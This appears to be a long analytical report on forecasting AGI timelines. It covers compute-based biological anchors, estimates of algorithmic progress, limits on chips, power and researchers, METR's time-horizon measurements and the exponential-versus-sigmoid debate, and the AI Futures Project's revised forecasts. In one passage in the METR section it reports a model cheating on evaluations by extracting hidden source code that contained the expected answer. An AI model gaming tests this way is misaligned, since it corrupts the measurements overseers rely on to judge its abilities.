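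More recent estimates differ at least as much. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found a threefold gain a year in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about fourfold, or perhaps 6.3-fold if some improvements are worth more in larger models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, describes the Ho paper as the standard source. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16- to 60-fold a year, which includes the training that follows pretraining. The table combines each rate with the observed 3.6-fold growth in computation and applies the result from 2020.

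| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | A 12-order gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3× | 2038 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 2035 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2032 |
| *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | 4× to 6.3× | 2029–2030 |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2025–2027 |

At the top rate, AI would already have crossed the gap. But MIRI measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a level that some earlier model had already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a large one's answers, an advantage the first developer to reach that level did not have. Newer models may also have had more practice on the kinds of questions in the tests. Since the first AGI will have no earlier AGI to catch up with, the lower estimates are probably a better guide to its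 date. Even the choice between threefold and 6.3-fold changes that date by about three years.

### Do the anchors tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected Cotra's method. He didn't believe that the computation done by a brain, or by worms over several hundred million years, had any bearing on how much it takes to train an AI. If he is right, averaging the six anchors doesn't help. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but not when the estimates are irrelevant to it. Roodman had a related worry about an early draft. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes him as mainly criticizing the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

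Alexander argued that the odd anchors did no harm, because the most plausible one sits near the middle and deleting all the others would barely change the result. This is the medium-horizon anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Cotra gave 35% of the probability to the anchors below it and 35% to those above. Critics replied that if a method produces a requirement based on worms, there is reason to doubt its more plausible results too.

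The low and high anchors also cancel out only for the median. Most of the 10% chance of AGI by 2031 came from the anchors that required the least computing power, and much of the chance that it would not arrive by 2100 came from those that required the most. Anyone who wanted to know how likely AGI was within ten years, or whether it would arrive at all, was relying on the parts of the estimate that Alexander says one could delete.

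He thinks experience has since ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is how long training has to wait for useful feedback. A finished model may manage tasks much longer than its training horizon, and Cotra explicitly allowed for this in her short-horizon hypothesis, where skills learned over seconds could carry over to longer work.

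Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. Someone who thinks that training would probably take no more computation than evolution did can set a rough upper limit without knowing how much computation is actually needed. But on Cotra's numbers the likely requirements run from 10^28 to 10^41, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her full distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. These estimates support a fairly high probability that AGI will arrive this century, if growth continues, much better than they support a date of 2052.

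### Would a new method come first?

Yudkowsky's second objection was that researchers would look for better methods rather than wait until the 2050s for existing ones to become affordable, and a new method could make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but by 1920 people could, and steady efficiency gains do not describe that change well. He therefore expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning (the training of large neural networks) succeeded early or because another method replaced it.

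Alexander replies that no such replacement has appeared. AI has improved mostly through larger data centres and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect a date before 2050, by the first of his two routes.

Alexander and his critics then disagreed about models that reason at length before answering, which companies introduced in 2024. Alexander considers this a real change but too small to count as a new paradigm. His critics said it was exactly what Yudkowsky had meant. They pointed out that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. They concluded that much of the recent improvement must have come from something other than added training computation. Others answered that long reasoning soon becomes expensive, so it gives a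 boost without changing the long-run trend.

Ho and colleagues' threefold rate comes from data that end in 2023, before the reasoning models, so Cotra's figure was already far too low without them. Alexander seems right on that point. The higher estimates for later years may well include the effect of the new method used in those models. A forecaster can always count that method as algorithmic progress afterwards, but could not have predicted it by extending the 2020 trend.

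### A few numbers that decide the answer

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long report depended mostly on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does so for long enough, any computation will eventually become affordable, even a simulation of evolution, so the elaborate work on anchors adds little. Nostalgebraist also said in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

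The estimate of algorithmic progress, a neglected aside, turned out to matter more than the main argument because it has already made the forecast date wrong. Alexander expects AGI to arrive before chips stop getting cheaper, in which case the end of that trend will have mattered little. He also defends Cotra for saying openly which parts she had studied least.

A comparison by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much the other growth inputs could matter. It combined Cotra's distribution of computing requirements with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Changing only these growth rates moved her median from about 2050 to about 2090. The tournament's participants were too cautious, however. By the end of 2022, training GPT-4 had already cost more than they forecast for the largest training run in 2024.

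*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies a technical reason why Cotra's range of dates was too narrow. Hobbhahn objected that her model used fixed values for algorithmic progress and for the halving time of prices where it needed distributions. If she had let algorithmic progress lie anywhere between 1.3- and 3-fold a year, at a constant rate, and changed nothing else, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would have closed between 2033 and 2042, a range of nine years from one input and a single threshold. A model with distributions would have given early dates more than the roughly 10% probability that hers did, and would have shown her which input most needed checking.

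In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that in 2020 she put about 15% on transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By August 2022 her median had moved about ten years earlier, to 2040.

### Why the growth cannot last

The faster growth that brought these dates forward also uses up the available money, chips, power and researchers sooner. 80,000 Hours attributes the yearly growth in training computation to a 2.5-fold rise in spending, a gain of about 1.3-fold from better chips, and another of about 1.3-fold from adapting chips to AI work. Spending therefore accounts for almost two-thirds of the growth. 80,000 Hours expects the largest training runs to cost around $10 billion in about 2028. If the cost kept rising 2.5-fold a year, a single training run in 2038 would cost about as much as the world produces in a year.

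Chips could run short sooner. AI chips have multiplied faster than chip production as a whole because they took over factory capacity that had mostly made parts for phones. They already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Once their output doubles again, it can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need machines that only ASML makes, and from 2029 ASML may be able to support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by around 50% a year, the rate 80,000 Hours expects at some point after 2028.

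At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. The number of researchers is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases at the same pace would give it 300,000 in about 2033. Since each discovery makes the next one harder to find, algorithms will improve more slowly if the workforce stops growing exponentially. Slower growth in computing power would also leave researchers with fewer experiments to learn from.

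80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in computing power and the workforce both slow dramatically, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. The table shows how a slowdown would change a forecast in which effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2028. In the third column, only the growth of computing power slows, to 50% a year, while algorithms still improve threefold a year. In the last column, all progress takes three times as long.

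| Distance to the threshold in 2020 | No slowdown | Computing power slows | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 orders of magnitude | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 12 orders | 2032 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 15 orders | 2035 | 2038 | 2048 |

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude away, each year of fast growth within that range covers about 17% of it, while each year of slow growth covers about 6%. The yearly chance of AGI therefore falls by two-thirds when growth slows. This is why some forecasters put so much of their probability before the early 2030s. They would do so even if they knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in a wide range ahead, because years of fast growth cover more of any such range.

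These limits might be overcome. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, far less than the trillions that AI might earn. AI systems might also do enough of the research to make up for the shortage of researchers. 80,000 Hours expects that whether any of this happens in time will be settled between about 2028 and 2032. Absent a major pause, it gives very roughly a 40% chance to transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

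## METR's time horizon: an AI trend and the dispute over its shape

Cotra's anchors estimate when AGI will arrive from what goes into an AI system. Extrapolating from what AI systems can do would be more direct, but it requires a scale that stays useful as they improve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly everything right on each new test, and their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces it. METR got around this by ranking tasks from several tests by how long they take a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in that human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the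 tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's task suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of attempts at about four per task in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

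METR then runs each model six times on every task, or about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program scores the runs, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log2(t) = α/β.

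The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1 and 50% means even odds. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one. Estimating the 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

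A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mostly on the number of different tasks near that length.

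### Three growth rates

The table shows some of the models that set the trend. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR. The other rows come from METR (2026), the announcement of the new suite.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
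| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 | 318 to 3,960 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of METR's original paper, notes that growth may have sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR still estimated the doubling time at 196 days, or about seven months, for the period since 2019, but at 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

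Part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR uses. On the old suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 are 35% and 57% lower and GPT-5's is 55% higher, which makes the line between them steeper. METR considers the new suite an improvement but thinks its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

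On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a statistical fit from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate it. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

### Running out of hard tasks

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR could barely put an upper limit on its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just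 five of those. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating.

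METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal's figures are third-hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

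### A date for a test score

The trend gives a date as soon as someone picks a task length. Take a working month of 167 hours. From 12 hours in February 2026, that is

log2(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings

At 89 days per doubling, models would reach it in January 2027. The next table repeats the calculation for the other two growth rates and for both ends of Opus 4.6's interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
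|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

If Faisal's figures are right, the projection in the bottom row has already failed. A projection that instead starts from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and doubles every 3.6 months gives a date of April 2027.

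Cotra's forecasts show how much the choice of growth rate can matter within a year. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. To allow for faster recent growth, she forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The rate since 2024, extended from Claude Opus 4.5, gives just under 50 hours for September, close to the reported working week, whereas the 196-day rate gives about 15.

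These dates are all for reaching a score on a set of software tasks, not for AGI. A model with a horizon of a working month would complete about half of the month-long tasks in a suite like METR's, where every task is self-contained and a program can check the result. Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. It measures task length by how long a new hire or freelancer would take, and someone who already knows the project would work faster. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

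If AI's time horizon on some work needed for AGI is 1,000 times shorter than its horizon on software, and grows at the same rate, that work lags software by about ten doublings. AGI could then arrive roughly 2.4 years after a given software test score if horizons double every 89 days, or 5.4 years after if they double every 196 days. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels. But nobody has measured all the work an AGI would have to do, and some forecasters avoid the problem by using a long software horizon as a stand-in for automated coding.

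### A sigmoid through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025). The fitted curve has its inflection point, where it starts to flatten, at 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote the paper.

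METR had looked at the same kind of curve and put the inflection far in the future. The two groups measured error differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of four counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. By that measure, a curve that gives GPT-3.5 two minutes instead of its actual horizon of about 30 seconds is off by only a minute and a half. On METR's scale, that error is as large as giving GPT-5 nine hours instead of the 138 minutes METR then estimated.

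As a result, models from before late 2024 barely affect the sigmoid. On METR's old suite, the later models' time horizons rose from 56 minutes in February 2025 to 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. On a linear scale, that is close to a straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the sigmoid has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues scored both curves in minutes, the unit they had used to fit the sigmoid.

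A sigmoid of this type is at half its ceiling at the inflection. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fitted curve levels off at roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, scored 289 minutes on the old suite, but its interval included 200. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on the preprint. Even the bottom of the corrected interval, 318 minutes, is well above the ceiling. The new suite gives some models higher values, but raising the ceiling by 55%, the increase for GPT-5, would bring it only to about 310 minutes.

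That particular curve was wrong, then. Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential ones are. They also proposed a second model, which does not fail so easily:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size and data, and "reasoning" is what it gains from training to think at length before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid. The horizon is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. If each doubles every year, the horizon quadruples every year, and when one levels off, the horizon only doubles. Once both have levelled off, growth stops unless someone invents a third component, much as Stine's speed curve needed a new kind of vehicle.

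Their fit places the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and projects one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The November update reports continued exponential growth, with no sign of a plateau after that date. This doesn't refute the model, because progress slows only gradually after an inflection and new training methods could count as another component.

### Why early data can't settle it

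The algebra shows how little the early part of a sigmoid reveals about its ceiling. Let E be the value an exponential would have at some date and L the ceiling of the sigmoid that starts out along it. Then

sigmoid = E / (1 + E/L)

When the exponential is at 1% of the ceiling, the sigmoid is 1% below it. At 10% of the ceiling, the gap is 9%, and the sigmoid falls to half the exponential only when the exponential reaches the ceiling.

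If the exponential gives a horizon of 12 hours today, the true horizon would be 10.9 hours with a ceiling of 120 hours and 11.99 hours with a ceiling of 12,000. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is too wide to distinguish between them. Yet models would reach a horizon of one working month almost exactly when the exponential predicts with the higher ceiling, and never with the lower one. Measuring the growth rate wouldn't help much either. The lower ceiling would so far have lengthened a doubling time of 89 days by only 9 days, to 98, while METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 54 days wide, from 107 to 161.

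METR argues against fitting a sigmoid because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings, and adds that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. Ge and colleagues cite the same problem as a reason not to trust the exponential, writing that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". Both points are correct, so a forecaster who wants to know when growth will slow needs other evidence, such as the supply of chips, money and researchers.

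### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's logarithmic scale, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a task takes humans doubles. To test whether the two achievements are equal, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in their data, that could rise faster in some places than in others.

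Difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A half-hour task is hardly harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the next tenfold step. To check the curve, they fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, repeating this until each fifth was held out once. On average, it predicted better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was in predictions for GPT-4-era models, and the curve moved some of those models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

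This does not undermine the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track a real and steady rise in ability, with time labels that are misleading in places.

The labels matter for dates because the analysis had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and difficulty beyond that point might rise slowly or steeply. Suppose that beyond 16 hours each doubling of task length adds twice as much difficulty as before, while ability keeps growing at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 89 days. Models would then reach a horizon of one working month in November 2027 instead of January 2027. The longer tasks in METR's latest suite should help show how steeply difficulty rises,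 provided METR can get reliable human times for them.

### Horizons on real work

Critics have also questioned whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because even if METR's testers were all three times too slow, dates would move by only 1.6 doubling times. His objections would be stronger if the bias grew with task length.

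Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct comparison. Since September 2026 OpenAI has published how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks, and Google has released a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to estimate the length of task at which the agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then estimates how the newest models would do on METR's tasks from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The resulting time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

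Some of this gap is a matter of definition. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap with OpenAI's figure to about threefold. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. The last 80% horizon he takes from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

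OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), allows a rough check because it gives success rates for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours. If every task in a group has the length at the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula converts each pair of rates into a time horizon.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
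| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These figures support Naam's view of how long time horizons are. Horizons at OpenAI are far shorter than a working week, and the 80% horizon matches his, though partly by luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment.

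How fast the horizon grew depends on the success rate used. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's recent trend. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would complete half of its month-long tasks around the spring of 2029. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but that estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data: changing 35% to 36% in the table would remove the growth. Naam's claim about slow growth concerns 80% success and draws on OpenAI's more detailed data, so this check can neither confirm nor refute it.

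METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, but the two could plausibly grow at different rates on real work. METR removes confusing or broken tasks from its suite, while in an office some requests fail however short they are. If one in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. A better model will then raise the 50% horizon well before it raises the 80% horizon much.

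Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

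METR's November update moves in this direction by adding tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. If models fail every attempt at a kind of work, there is no task length at which they succeed half the time, so METR has no horizon to extrapolate for it.

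## Why dated AGI forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is the best-known group to use a long software horizon as a proxy for automated coding. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. It has since revised its dates four times, first moving them several years later and then moving them earlier again. It explained each revision in enough detail to show what had changed.

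The group mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. Its original forecast was for a *superhuman coder*, an AI as productive as a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. Later updates use an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A further step is a *superhuman AI researcher*, with which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, the closest of the four to AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

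The table gives each author's median, the date by which that author thought the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. Only dates in the same row are comparable, and a dash means the table has no figure.

| Milestone | Forecaster | April 2025 | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Eli Lifland | 2030 | – | – | – | – |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
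| Automated coder | Lifland | – | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| Automated coder | Brendan Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | – | – | – | about 2030 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Halstead | – | – | – | – | 2027 |

### Why the dates first moved later

The AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. With every input set to its median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group attributes about one year of the five-year difference to new estimates of the trend, partly because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. It attributes about another year to lower projections of the leading company's computing power and staff.

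The other three years came from changes to the model. The old version counted only researchers' labour as an input to better software, and adding the computing power they need for experiments made the forecast a year later. The largest change added two years by reducing the estimated help from AI systems that could do only part of the coding. Because ideas get harder to find, permanently doubling research productivity speeds up software progress only for a while. The old model had implicitly assumed that progress would stay twice as fast. It also had a bug that overstated the benefit of partly automated coding.

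Newspapers made the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, reporters compared the forecasters' old modal year, 2027, with their new medians. The mode is the single most likely year, and it comes before the median in a forecast with a long tail of late dates. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 all along. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the original forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

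### A faster trend and a lower threshold

By April 2026 forecast dates were moving earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave two main reasons. First, new models had stayed on METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Second, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% success, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

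The effect of the lower threshold is easy to work out:

log2(3 years / 1 year) = 1.6 doublings

At four months per doubling, the change in threshold brings the forecast forward by about six months. The faster trend had a larger effect. Suppose the best 80% horizon was one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year task then takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one, a difference of 19 months.

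Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half because his model is more complicated than a fixed doubling time. But Lifland's forecast suggests the same split, since his median moved by about as much and the authors mention no cut in his threshold.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the model again. They were unhappy with the time horizon because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. They preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

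wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the forecast at May 2028.

The threshold is less uncertain here than with time horizons, but the present level is more uncertain. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in an internal survey. The formula gives May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with a starting uplift of 4.

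The authors added a third method based on AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo writes that he was struck by how closely the three methods agreed and took this as some reason for confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the dates they already believed.

From August onwards, they also specified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. They had been vague about this before, so the earlier and later dates are not strictly comparable.

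### What faster-than-exponential growth does to the date

METR extrapolated its trend exponentially, but the AI Futures Project expects the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. It argues that AI systems will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the curve must reach infinity at some date, as von Foerster's population curve did.

Such a curve results if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take ten times as long as the first. The table gives the wait in months from a one-hour horizon, with and without this assumption.

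| First doubling takes | Constant doublings, 3-year threshold | Constant, 1-year | Shrinking doublings, 3-year threshold | Shrinking, 1-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 | 60 | 40 | 38 |
| 4 months | 50 | 44 | 29 | 27 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, cutting the threshold from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by two or three months instead of six to nine. A forecaster who assumes this can worry much less about the threshold but has to be right about the shape of the curve, which can move the date by years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that a pure exponential would delay his date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, a pure exponential gave 2030.

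METR's trend had sped up since 2024, which could have been the start of a curve that shoots to infinity. Kokotajlo was inclined to doubt this at the time, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some that nobody expects to follow such a curve. A more ordinary explanation was that companies had begun to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could not keep increasing that computing power at the same rate, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Ten months later, METR finished a study that provided evidence against his view.

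### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

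METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

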